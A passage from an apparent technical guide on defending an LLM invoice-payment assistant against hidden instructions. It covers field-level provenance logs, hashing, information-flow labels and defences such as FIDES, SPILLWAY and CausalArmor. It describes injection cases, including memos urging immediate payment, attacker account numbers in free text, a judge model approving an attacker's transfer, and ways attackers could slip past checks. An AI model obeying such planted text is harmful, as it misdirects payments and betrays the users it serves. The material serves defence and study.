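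To test whether the model needs the memo, a payment team can run the assistant on a few hundred of its old invoices, once with the memos and once without, and compare the prepared payments with those the company made. If the results are equally good, the model doesn't need the memo. If some are worse without the memos, the team can check whether a month, an order number or a fixed category would have been enough for those invoices.

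In the example, the team finds that the memo makes no difference to the payments, but the accounts department wants it on the bank transfer. The assistant therefore passes it by reference, and the model receives this record, with line breaks added for display:

```text
{"amount":1840,"currency":"EUR","due_date":"2026-11-16",
"invoice_id":"INV-2041","memo":"TEXT_1",
"supplier":{"name":"Northfield Paper Ltd"}}
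```

None of the five concealed items remains in the prompt. The amount and due date are still only the supplier's claims, so the assistant compares them with the purchase order before the clerk sees the payment.

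## Recording where each value came from

The filter has kept all five concealed items out of the prompt, so the prompt doesn't show that the platform sent them. An auditor who asks about them in six months will have to rely on a log. That log needs a provenance record for every value, not just an entry such as "invoice INV-2041 received", because the invoice had hidden text in several places and the filter treated each place differently.

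### Copied values and contributing values

Database researchers took up this problem when people began to copy and combine online data that nobody controlled centrally. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a result exists, from where-provenance, the location a value came from. Their model covers XML as well as database tables.

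Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the difference between why an answer exists and where its values came from, using a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and one answer is HarborCruz, 831-3000. The answer depends on two rows, the agency's own entry and its boat tour to Monterey, but the phone number comes from a single cell in the agency's entry. Deleting the tour's row would remove the answer, even though the phone number isn't stored there.

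The agency's name is in both tables, so the query can take it from either and return the same answer with different where-provenance. Similarly, the payment assistant can take "Northfield Paper Ltd" from the invoice or from the company's supplier file, and the model's record looks the same in both cases. The log therefore has to identify the version of the filter code as well as the data.

Where-provenance is the more useful of the two for hidden text because it identifies the field that a sentence in the prompt came from. It does not show whether the sentence affected the payment. It also does not cover a value that has an effect without reaching the prompt, such as a due date that determines which invoices the assistant handles today.

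Strictly, where-provenance covers only exact copies. The cleaned supplier name is 40 characters shorter than the one received, and `TEXT_1`, which stands in for the memo, is not in the invoice. The log therefore needs a looser relation to link these two values to their sources.

### The PROV vocabulary

W3C's PROV standard has one. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability. An entity can be a single value. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, describes an activity as something that occurs over a period of time and acts on entities, and an agent as whoever bears responsibility. (An agent in this sense can be a company or a person, not just an AI system.) Four relations are enough for the supplier's name:

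| PROV relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| was attributed to | Received name | Supplier platform |
| used | Cleaning step | Received name |
| was generated by | Cleaned name | Cleaning step |
| was derived from | Cleaned name | Received name |

W3C's PROV-DICTIONARY extension describes collections of keys and entities, which suits a record with named fields. A small team can keep its log in an ordinary database and use these relation names so it can export the log to other tools later.

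### Three ways to write a field path

The paths used so far, such as `/supplier/name`, follow RFC 6901, *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Pointer* (Bryan, Zyp and Nottingham, 2013). A pointer lists the keys from the top of the record down to the value, with a slash before each. Array positions count from zero, so `/items/0` is the first line item. An empty pointer refers to the whole record, and a single slash refers to a field whose name is empty.

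A key can itself contain a slash, which the pointer writes as `~1`. The tilde then needs an escape too, and becomes `~0`. The key `a/b` has the pointer `/a~1b`, and `m~n` has `/m~0n`. This function builds a pointer from a list of keys and positions:

```python
def pointer(steps):
    result = ""
    for step in steps:
        text = str(step).replace("~", "~0").replace("/", "~1")
        result += "/" + text
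    return result
```

The function has to escape tildes before slashes, or it would also escape the tilde in each `~1` that replaces a slash. A program that reads pointers works in the opposite order, turning `~1` into a slash and then `~0` into a tilde. Otherwise `~01`, which stands for the key `~1`, would come out as a slash.

IETF's *JSONPath*, RFC 9535, defines a query language in which one query can select many values. Several queries can also select the same value, as `$.supplier.name` and `$["supplier"]["name"]` do. The standard therefore defines exactly one normalised path for each value in a record, in this case `$['supplier']['name']`. Software can compare the normalised paths in a log as plain text.

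The normalised path also avoids an ambiguity in JSON Pointer. The pointer `/taxes/0` can mean the first entry of an array or a field named "0". The normalised path is `$['taxes'][0]` for the array entry and `$['taxes']['0']` for the field. Software can therefore convert a normalised path to a pointer without seeing the record, but it sometimes needs the record to convert a pointer to a normalised path.

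XML uses XPath, which inspired JSONPath. It has a notation for attributes and counts from one:

| Value | JSON Pointer | Normalised JSONPath | XPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | `/supplier/name` | `$['supplier']['name']` | `/invoice/supplier/name` |
| First line item | `/items/0` | `$['items'][0]` | `/invoice/item[1]` |
| `remark` attribute | None | None | `/invoice/supplier/@remark` |

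A converter that overlooks the different counting will point to the neighbouring item, usually without an error.

### Where paths fail

Repeated keys share one path, so both amounts in the first version of the invoice are at `/amount`. JSON Pointer (RFC 6901) makes the lookup fail in this case, and under JSONPath (RFC 9535) the result is unpredictable.

Neither JSON notation can point to a key itself. Under the IETF's standard, a query can select the values in an object but not their keys. If the hidden text is in a key, as it was in the `taxes` example, the path leads to the harmless number next to it, so the log entry needs an extra mark to show that the text was in the key.

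Filtering can change array positions. Suppose an invoice has three line items and the filter drops the middle one. The last item moves from `/items/2` to `/items/1`, so an analyst who looks up `/items/1` in the received invoice will find the dropped item. A normalised path identifies a value only within one record. Each log entry should therefore give the value's path in both the received and filtered records, and the log should hold a hash of each record.

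In XML, the meaning of the path `/invoice/x:processing_note` depends on which namespace `x` stands for in the program that evaluates it. Another program may use `x` for a different namespace, or the next invoice may use another prefix for the same one. The log can avoid this by storing the element's name with the full namespace identifier instead of the prefix. Some hidden text in XML has no XPath, because parsing merges it into the memo or discards it.

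Different paths can also look alike because neither JSON standard requires Unicode normalisation of keys. A log viewer can help distinguish them by showing the code points of any unusual character.

Byte positions solve most of these problems, because they refer to the received file and not to anyone's reading of it. Take this short record, with the first byte counted as 0:

```text
{"amount":1840.00,"amount":18400.00}
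```

The two amounts are at bytes 10–16 and 27–34, so their positions distinguish them in the log. Byte positions can also locate keys, comments, CDATA sections and stray text after the final bracket.

Python's standard JSON parser reports a position only when it finds a syntax error, so a team that wants the position of every value needs a second parser. This brings back the risk that the two parsers will read the same input differently. The second parser should therefore supply only positions, and the software can check each one by extracting the bytes there, parsing them and comparing the result with the value that the filter used.

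### The invoice's provenance record

The platform sent the invoice three times, so the log has three entries. Suppose the third version arrived on a single line, with its invisible characters written directly and not as escapes. It is then 345 bytes long, and its entry begins like this:

```json
{
  "entry": 3,
  "trace_id": "TRACE-7",
  "source": "supplier platform, invoice service",
  "received_at": "2026-10-06T09:14:05Z",
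  "received_length": 345,
  "received_hash": "HASH-1",
  "canonical_hash": "HASH-1",
  "schema": "invoice, version 1",
  "filter": "release 12",
  "outcome": "accepted",
  "model_record_hash": "HASH-2",
  "message": "MESSAGE-4"
}
```

The `source` comes from the assistant's own configuration because a server's self-reported name doesn't prove its identity. The hash of the received bytes equals the canonical hash because the platform happened to send the invoice in canonical form.

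The record that the model receives is 139 bytes long. These are the positions of the six values in both versions, without quotation marks:

| Field path | Bytes received | Disposition | Rule applied | Bytes in the model's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/amount` | 10–13 | Kept | Range | 10–13 |
| `/currency` | 27–29 | Kept | List of codes | 27–29 |
| `/due_date` | 44–53 | Kept | Date pattern | 44–53 |
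| `/invoice_id` | 70–77 | Kept | Number pattern | 70–77 |
| `/memo` | 88–139 | Altered | Replaced by `TEXT_1` | 88–93 |
| `/supplier/name` | 162–341 | Altered | Invisible characters removed | 116–135 |

The full entry for the supplier's name looks like this:

```json
{
  "received_path": "/supplier/name",
  "received_bytes": [162, 341],
  "received_value_hash": "HASH-3",
  "disposition": "altered",
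  "rule": "clean_name",
  "characters_removed": 40,
  "removed_text": "STORE-118",
  "model_path": "/supplier/name",
  "model_bytes": [116, 135],
  "model_value_hash": "HASH-4"
}
```

`STORE-118` is the reference number for the removed characters, which are kept in a separate store. The memo's entry also lists the clerk's screen and the bank transfer as destinations, because the text went to both without passing through the prompt.

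Each position is measured from the start of the model's record, and `MESSAGE-4` identifies the message that contains that record. A position in the whole prompt would be less useful because many agents resend the entire conversation to the model at every step, so the same text can appear at different positions in several prompts. Some agents also replace old messages with a model-written summary. After that, no exact copy of the value may remain, so the log can record only that the summary derives from the invoice.

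The entries for the rejected versions are shorter. The entry for version one has the byte positions of the two amounts but no canonical hash, because of the repeated key. The entry for version two has a canonical hash and records the two undeclared fields. The filter never checked the characters in either version, so neither entry records the invisible ones in the supplier's name. An analyst has to examine the original bytes to find out whether those characters were there from the beginning.

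### What to capture at intake

Cheney and colleagues distinguish eager from lazy provenance. An eager system carries notes along as it transforms the data, which costs time and storage. A lazy system works out the origin of a value when someone asks, using the source data, the output and the transformation. It slows nothing down in normal operation, but it fails if the source data is no longer available. They also mention a system that combines both approaches, and the payment assistant can do the same:

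| Capture at the time | Recompute later from the received bytes |
|---|---|
| Received bytes, time and source | Canonical form and its hash |
| Versions of the parser, schema and filter | Field paths and byte positions |
| Link between `TEXT_1` and the memo | Disposition of each field |
| Outside data the filter used, such as the supplier list that day | Number of characters removed |
| The prompt and the model's version | Hashes of single values |

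Recomputing requires the same software versions that processed the original input. A newer parser may read an ambiguous record differently, and a newer filter may remove more characters. An analyst would then describe what the current software would have done, not what the old software did.

Once the team deletes the received bytes, it can no longer obtain the information in the right-hand column. A team that keeps invoices for ten years therefore needs to store very little else, while one that deletes them after a month should write complete entries at intake. For a record of six fields, complete entries are short enough to be worth writing in either case.

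### Keeping dropped text away from people and models

An investigation may need the exact wording of a hidden instruction, so the team should keep dropped text for a while, but outside the main log. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how developers trace the behaviour of AI agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such records can contain personal data, confidential documents and passwords. They call for access control, encryption, fixed retention periods and collecting less data.

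For the invoice, the main log can hold paths, dispositions and hashes, and the separate store can hold the received bytes, the memo and the removed characters. The assistant's account can write to this store but not read from it. The orchestrator needs the memo for the bank transfer, so it keeps its own temporary copy. The stored text may include personal data, because the supplier may be one person trading under their own name and an undeclared field can contain anything, including somebody else's details. The team might therefore delete the text after 90 days unless an investigation needs it.

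Keeping the hidden text out of the log also protects models that read the log. Developers often ask an AI assistant to explain a log or find the cause of a failure, and that assistant may be able to run commands. If the log contains the hidden instruction, it can reach the assistant even though the filter kept it from the first model. Tenable's attack on Google's log summaries worked this way. Encoding the text in another alphabet is poor protection, because a model with access to a programming tool can decode it. Encryption works if the model's account has no key.

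Field paths need the same care, because the sender chooses the name of an undeclared field. The entry for `remark` in the second invoice could therefore give the path as `/supplier/undeclared-1`, with the real name in the separate store. This makes the log a little harder to read. A team can still log the real names of fields on its own list, such as those the platform has announced for its next version.

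### Guessing a value from its hash

Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but anyone can hash guesses and compare. This is easy when a field has few possible values, and a strict schema reduces the number further:

| Field | Possible values | Time at one million guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| `currency` | 3 | Immediate |
| `amount`, in cents up to 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 seconds |
| `invoice_id`, four to eight digits | 111,110,000 | Under 2 minutes |

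A plain hash of the amount is therefore almost as revealing as the amount itself. Adding a random number to each value before hashing doesn't help if the number is stored next to the hash, since someone guessing the amount can add it too. Hashes of whole records can leak in the same way, because a person who knows every field of an invoice except the amount can try all five million versions.

A keyed hash solves this by including a secret key in the computation. Guessing a value from its hash then requires the key, which should be kept outside the log. Equal values still produce equal hashes, so an analyst can see, without reading the hidden text, that the same text arrived in twelve invoices. The example record uses keyed hashes. If the platform needs to compare the invoice with its own copy, the team can put a plain hash of the received bytes in the separate store.

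### Detecting changes to the log

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody has secretly edited it. Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance: a record may be merely logged, tamper-evident (changes to it can be detected), or attested (an outsider can verify it). None of the descriptions they reviewed establishes more than the lowest level. This level is adequate for debugging, where the people who read the log also produced it, but not for an audit.

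A simple way to make changes visible is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one:

1. The assistant writes entry 3 with a hash of entry 2.
2. If someone later edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 3.
3. To hide the edit, that person has to rewrite entry 3 and every later entry.
4. Once a day, the assistant sends the latest hash to a system that the payment team cannot change, such as the auditor's.

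Someone with full access could rebuild the chain or cut off its newest entries, but the daily hash means they can do so unnoticed only for entries written since the last hash.

Wang and colleagues point out that tamper-evidence conflicts with collecting less data, since an auditor may want to check the material a company removes for privacy. Keeping the dropped text in a separate store eases this conflict. The chain covers the main log, which contains keyed hashes but no dropped text, so the team can delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain. Afterwards the auditor can still see that the filter removed 40 characters from the supplier's name on 6 October, but can't read them. If the team also destroys the key for that period, nobody can test guesses against the hashes.

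A hash chain does nothing for accuracy. If the filter logs the wrong path, the chain faithfully preserves the mistake.

### Trace identifiers and current practice

Most companies already trace requests across their systems, often with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. It describes a run as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. One span might cover the call to `get_invoice` and another the call to the payment tool.

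According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 revision documents how to send OpenTelemetry's trace context between client and server, in the `_meta` field under the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The revision also removes sessions from the protocol, so analysts can no longer group logged calls by session. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send a new request with a new number. If both requests carry the same trace identifier, an analyst can still see that they were attempts to fetch the same invoice. The revision also phases out MCP's own logging feature and suggests OpenTelemetry as one replacement.

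These identifiers connect requests and steps, but they don't record which field of a result a piece of text came from. The payment team can make that link by storing the trace identifier in its provenance record, as the example does with `TRACE-7`. An analyst can then go from a suspicious payment to the trace, then to the invoice's entry, and then to the field. The team should keep field values and supplier names out of `baggage`, because the client sends its contents to the server. It should also check whether its tracing software saves complete tool results, since this would copy the dropped text into a log that many people and programs can read.

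Research systems rarely record incoming fields either. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and list six levels of detail, from a whole run to single tokens. The parameter level is the closest to a field, but it tracks values passed into a tool call, not those in an invoice that the call returns. Agent monitoring systems such as AgentOps and AgentTrace mostly record steps. The survey covers only a selection of works, which Wang and colleagues classified themselves, so other systems may well record more detail.

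Wang and colleagues also give a reason not to log in ever finer detail: no log, however detailed, shows that one value caused an action. In their example of an agent that an auditor must later examine, they advise keeping the log at the level of steps and spending the money on the ability to replay a run.

This is a good argument against recording every token, but field entries are useful for a different reason. They record what arrived, what the filter removed and what the model received, which is the information needed to choose which value to change in a replay. They are also reliable, because ordinary code writes them as it handles each value. Wang and colleagues call such records instrumented and rank them above declared records, in which the agent reports its own sources. Asking the model afterwards which field it relied on would produce a declared record, which could be wrong.

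## Using the records to restrict actions and trace causes

The provenance record links each value in the model's prompt to a field of the invoice. The payment assistant can check this record before it acts and refuse a payment that depends on untrusted text. After an incident, an analyst can use the record to find out which field, if any, led to the payment.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

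A label is a mark of trust or secrecy that stays with a value and passes to anything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses integrity labels, which mark a value as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which mark it as public or secret or list the people who may read it.

An output takes the most restrictive label among all its inputs. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

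ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the mildest label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret. For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose the accounts department, the auditor and the supplier may read the invoice, while the accounts department, the auditor and the purchasing team may read the company's supplier file. A summary of the two may then go only to the accounts department and the auditor.

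When the model proposes a tool call, software checks the labels on the decision to make the call and on each argument. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if it comes from trusted data. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read that data. The second policy doesn't stop an injection, but it limits what the injection can leak.

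### The invoice with one label and with six

Suppose the payment tool takes a payee, an amount, a date and a note. The policy requires the decision to call the tool, the payee, the amount and the date to be trusted, but allows the note to be untrusted.

In the simplest scheme, the assistant gives the whole invoice a single label, "untrusted", because the supplier wrote parts of it. The model then reads the invoice together with the trusted system prompt and the clerk's trusted request. By the combination rule, everything the model writes next is untrusted, including the decision to pay. The policy therefore blocks the payment, even when the invoice is honest.

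The alternative is to label each field. Costa and colleagues' system attaches labels to the nodes of a JSON result, and a label on one node covers everything below it. The payment team can label the values like this:

| Value | Where the assistant gets it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name and bank account | Company's supplier file | Trusted |
| Amount, currency, due date | Purchase order, after a comparison with the invoice | Trusted |
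| Invoice number | Invoice, limited to `INV-` and four to eight digits | Untrusted, then relabelled as trusted |
| Memo | Invoice, but the model sees only `TEXT_1` | Untrusted |

The model now reads only trusted values and the name `TEXT_1`, so its decision to pay is trusted. The payee, amount and date pass the check. The orchestrator fills in the memo as the note. The policy allows the note to be untrusted, so the payment goes through.

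The invoice number needs an exception, because the combination rule never turns untrusted data into trusted data. Deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. Costa and colleagues base the decision to allow it on the value's type. They rank types by how much information each can carry, with true-or-false values lowest, choices from a fixed list next, and strings highest. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false value, which gives the sender one bit of influence, and refuse an untrusted string. The accepted value may still be incorrect, as any typed value may.

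If the clerk later asks the assistant what the memo says, and the model reads it, the conversation becomes untrusted and stays that way. The policy would block the next payment in that conversation, so it makes sense to start a new conversation for each invoice.

The scheme also depends on correct initial labels. If a team labels everything from the platform as trusted because the platform is a business partner, the memo gets the same status as the purchase order, and every check passes. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their labels don't protect against a poisoned description.

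### CaMeL and FIDES

Two agent designs from 2025 apply these rules to real models. Both use the two-model pattern, in which the model that plans the task refers to untrusted text only by name. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks which data flows into which tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

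FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns a JSON record, FIDES goes through it node by node and hides only the nodes whose labels would make the conversation more restricted. The planning model sees the rest. It then has three ways to use a hidden value:

1. It can pass the value to a tool by name.
2. It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the value, in a format that a schema fixes in advance.
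3. It can open the value and read it, after which the conversation takes on the value's label.

CaMeL's planner can't handle a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do list", because planning the necessary tool calls requires reading the list, which the planner can't do. FIDES can open the list, but any consequential call after that breaks the policy unless a person approves it.

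With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so the protection comes from the checks rather than from hiding text. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the mechanisms FIDES adds reduced utility by 6.3%.

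Designs like CaMeL and FIDES compare less favourably with an agent that has no defence. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put the loss at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. They consider the comparison unfair because a company wouldn't let an undefended agent make payments by itself. It would have a person approve each one, and the benchmark doesn't count this work.

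They therefore count approvals. Even basic label tracking cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the agent needs approval only when a call breaks the policy. Their own design, Prudentia, also shows the planning model the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted text too early. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

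Part of the gain comes from letting the user endorse data instead of individual actions. If an untrusted email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. Hidden text makes this risky because the user may endorse more than the screen shows, so an endorsement screen needs the same character checks as any other approval screen. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in runs without an attack and assumed that the user would say yes, so their results don't show how often people would endorse a malicious record.

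The guarantee in FIDES is also formally limited to data that flows directly into a tool call, and does not cover what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes. For example, a supplier who sees that a payment came early learns something about how the assistant handled the invoice. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because blocking such inferences would rule out most useful tool calls.

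### Deciding where an action may go

For many tools, the main danger is that money or data goes to the wrong recipient. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) checks only the recipient of an action, so the model can still read tool results and plan freely. The method is based on the observation that tools usually return identities in typed fields, such as an email's sender or a payment's recipient, while injected instructions usually sit in free text.

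SPILLWAY collects the identities from the objects that tools return, before anything turns those objects into text for the model. When the agent proposes a payment or a message, ordinary code looks up the target:

- If the user named the target, it passes.
- If the target appears only in tool output, it passes when a read-only tool returned it in a typed identity field and it doesn't also appear in free text.
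- Any other target fails, unless one of a few fixed rules covers it or a local judge model restores the call.

Two restrictions keep an attacker from adding to the collection through the agent's own actions. Tools that write data add nothing to it, and neither do reads whose arguments came from unapproved tool output.

A second part of the system uses fixed rules to remove instruction-like passages before the model reads them, and stores them. The system never consults the judge about a target that appears in the removed text. When Lim and colleagues ran the judge without the evidence from the removed text, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

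They tested three small or older models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and compared SPILLWAY with other defences. DRIFT checks each call against a plan, ROPE uses a model to choose which sources a task may draw on, and MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden. These are averages over the twelve combinations:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
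|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |

SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second per task. None of the 2,847 attacks on it succeeded, which puts the true success rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence if the attempts are independent. That bound applies only to one standard attack text, and one of the removal rules targets the markers around that text. But the lookup doesn't depend on that rule. No attacks succeeded on the one model where Lim and colleagues tested the lookup without the removal step and the judge.

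Other attacks did slightly better. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% without a defence. A set of optimised attacks held back from development succeeded 1.4% of the time. In both cases the researchers replayed finished texts, so the attacker could not adapt to SPILLWAY.

For the payment assistant, the lookup would refuse a transfer to an account number that appears only in the memo. But if the platform returned a bank account in a typed field, the lookup would accept it regardless of who had filled it in. Lim and colleagues exclude tool providers that put an attacker's values in such fields, but they did test emails sent from the attacker's own address, which appears in the typed sender field. The attack succeeded against the undefended agent in only one of 126 attempts, so the test is weak evidence. In that attempt, an agent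 protected only by the lookup also tried to email the attacker, and the lookup refused because the injected text repeated the address. With the removal step switched on, the agent never proposed the email. An attacker who left the address out of the text would have got past the rule against repetition.

The check doesn't cover content either. An agent that sends false information to the right person passes.

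### What labels can't follow through a model

Labels are exact when ordinary code copies values. If a program copies the supplier's name into a payment, the name's label goes with it but the memo's does not. A model, however, computes each new word from everything in the prompt, so data-flow tracking can't identify which earlier words affected it.

Suppose the model reads all six fields and writes "Pay 1840 EUR today". None of these words comes from the memo, but the memo may still have caused the model to write "today". The model could also have written the same text because the clerk's request was urgent, so the output alone doesn't show whether the memo had any effect.

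A system can mark the whole output as untrusted, as FIDES does. This is safe, but after a few tool results almost everything carries the most restrictive label, so the labels no longer distinguish one action from another. Alternatively, it can estimate which inputs influenced the output and combine only their labels. If the estimate is wrong, untrusted text can influence an action that the log records as trusted.

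Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that makes such an estimate safer. It estimates which messages influenced the response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. A bad estimate can make the new response worse, but the new response's label is still right because the model didn't read the messages that were left out. The choice of messages may still depend slightly on untrusted text. Each step requires a second response.

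### Removing one field at a time

After an incident there is more time, and the analyst can test influence directly. Suppose that in September, before the team began to withhold memos, the assistant paid an invoice on the day it arrived instead of on its due date. The model had read all six fields. The analyst reruns the same step many times with the complete record, then with one field removed, and compares how often the early payment occurs:

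effect of field *i* = P(action with all fields) − P(action without field *i*)

A single rerun isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With 20 runs for the complete record and 20 for each of the six fields, the analyst needs 140 runs. The payment tool has to be a dummy, and every other tool should return its stored result from September.

The results might look like this:

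| Field removed | Runs with an early payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | |
| `memo` | 1 of 20 | 0.85 |
| `due_date` | 16 of 20 | 0.10 |
| `invoice_id` | 17 of 20 | 0.05 |
| `amount` | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| `currency` | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| `supplier.name` | 19 of 20 | −0.05 |

Of the six effects, only the memo's is large enough to distinguish from chance. With 20 runs per version, chance alone can move the difference between two versions by about 0.3 in either direction when both probabilities are near one half. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 190 runs per version, or more than 1,300 in total. The analyst can use fewer runs by starting with 20 per version and adding more only for the fields that remain in doubt.

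Removing a field usually means replacing its value with a neutral one of the same kind, such as "Paper delivery, September" for the memo, because a missing field can itself change what the model does. An invoice with no due date is unusual, for example, and the model might pay at once or ask a question because the date is missing.

The reruns must also start just before the model first read the record. If they start later, the prompt already contains the model's reasoning about the memo, and that reasoning stays there even when the memo is removed.

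### When two fields hide each other

The method fails if two fields carry the same instruction. Suppose the memo and the supplier's name both ask for immediate payment, and either one is enough to get it. In another case, each field contains half of the instruction and the model needs both:

| Version | Same instruction in both fields | Instruction split between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both fields present | 0.90 | 0.90 |
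| Memo removed | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Name removed | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Both removed | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When two fields each hold a copy of the instruction, removing either one alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 0.85. An analyst who only removed fields one at a time would clear both. When the instruction is split between two fields, removing either one has an effect of 0.85. The effects of single fields therefore can't be treated as shares of a total.

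Removing fields in pairs exposes the two copies. Six fields form 15 pairs, which takes another 300 runs at 20 runs each, and testing every combination of fields would take 64 × 20 = 1,280. The analyst can often use fewer runs by keeping one field at a time and replacing the other five, which takes 120. Each copy then triggers the payment by itself. This test misses the split instruction, but removing fields one at a time has already exposed it.

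The log can help the analyst choose the pairs. Exact copies of a text have the same keyed hash, so the analyst can find them without reruns, but reworded copies do not match. The analyst can also start by removing all the free text at once. If the early payments continue, the cause is probably not in the free text.

### Estimating influence from probabilities

Rerunning a prompt estimates an output's probability by counting how often that output appears. Some models provide the probability of each token in a given text, so the output's probability can be calculated directly. Context-attribution methods use these probabilities to score how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output. They compare the output's log-probability with and without that part, which takes one scoring pass per version of the prompt instead of 20 runs.

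Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, turned such a score into a defence that works while the agent is running. When the agent proposes a consequential action *Y* in context *C*, the software computes for each part *X* of the context

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

and divides the result by the number of tokens in *Y*, so that long and short actions are comparable. It does this for the user's request and for each tool result. Normally the request contributes most. If a tool result contributes more, CausalArmor has a model clean that result, blanks out the agent's later reasoning, and lets the agent choose again.

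The agents in the tests ran on commercial models, which typically don't provide these probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculated them with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. It processes a single batch containing the full context, a version without the user's request, and, for each tool result, a version without that result. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on AttriBoT, a set of techniques for calculating such scores with less compute, in which two models' scores correlated at 0.94 even when one model was ten times larger than the other. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, models above 12 billion parameters gave almost complete protection, and smaller ones missed more attacks.

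Attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time in their AgentDojo tests, averaged over models and attacks. Without the step that blanks out reasoning, the rate was 1.75%, which supports the warning above about starting reruns too late. In DoomArena, a harder benchmark, the attacker reads the conversation and rewrites the database as it goes. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.87% to 3.65% on that benchmark. Task completion without an attack fell from 73.57% to 70.96%, and each task took 1.38 times as long.

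These scores have three weaknesses for an investigation. First, they describe the smaller model, while the analyst wants to know about the one that made the payment. Second, they measure relative changes in probability, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives the same score (2.89 before division by length) as a fall from 0.0018 to 0.0001, which hardly matters in practice. Third, they can miss repeated instructions. CausalArmor treats each tool result as one unit, so two copies of an instruction in one invoice are removed together, but when the copies are in separate invoices, one remains when the other is removed, which can keep both scores low. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence thinly enough to escape detection, but they argue that this is hard in natural language because an instruction tends to be concentrated in one place. They suggest testing groups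 of tool results in future.

### Reconstructing a path from the log

NeuroTaint is meant for an analyst who has a complete log and wants to know whether text from one tool result influenced a later action. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe four tests for text that is still visible in the action, which the software tries in order:

1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the tool result on arrival.
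2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of each text.
4. It repeats that comparison for short pieces of the source, so that one bad sentence in a long page isn't lost.

If all four find nothing, the text may still have influenced which action the agent chose. NeuroTaint then prompts a second model with two versions of the history, the original and one with the tool result replaced by something neutral, to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. It repeats this for each source. It also saves its labels with anything the agent writes to long-term memory, so it can connect a document stored on Monday with a report written on Thursday.

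Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 paths and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. FIDES, the comparison system, had a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 54.0%. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times, and most of its false alarms involved an action on the same topic as the source. Where the source influenced only the choice of action, NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 paths. The audit took 0.25 seconds per execution on average, and each question to the second model used 457 tokens.

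The comparison with FIDES needs some caution because FIDES is designed to block actions. It treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a risk, whether or not the text had an effect. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that counts unsafe actions, the two systems were practically equal.

A more serious problem for investigators is what the labels in the benchmark mean. A scenario counts as a path if its designers intended one, and nobody checked by rerunning the agent without the source. The high scores show that NeuroTaint recognises the intended patterns. They don't show that its answers agree with measured effects. The second model also only predicts what the agent would have done, and its stated confidence is its own report. An analyst can use NeuroTaint to narrow a long log down to a few suspicious tool results and then test those with reruns:

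| Method | What it measures | Work for a six-field record |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Change in how often the action occurs | 140 runs |
| Probability scores | Change in the log-probability of one exact action | 7 scored versions |
| NeuroTaint | Similarity of text, then a model's prediction | At most one question per source |

### Present, read, and causal

An incident report can make three different claims about a piece of hidden text, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

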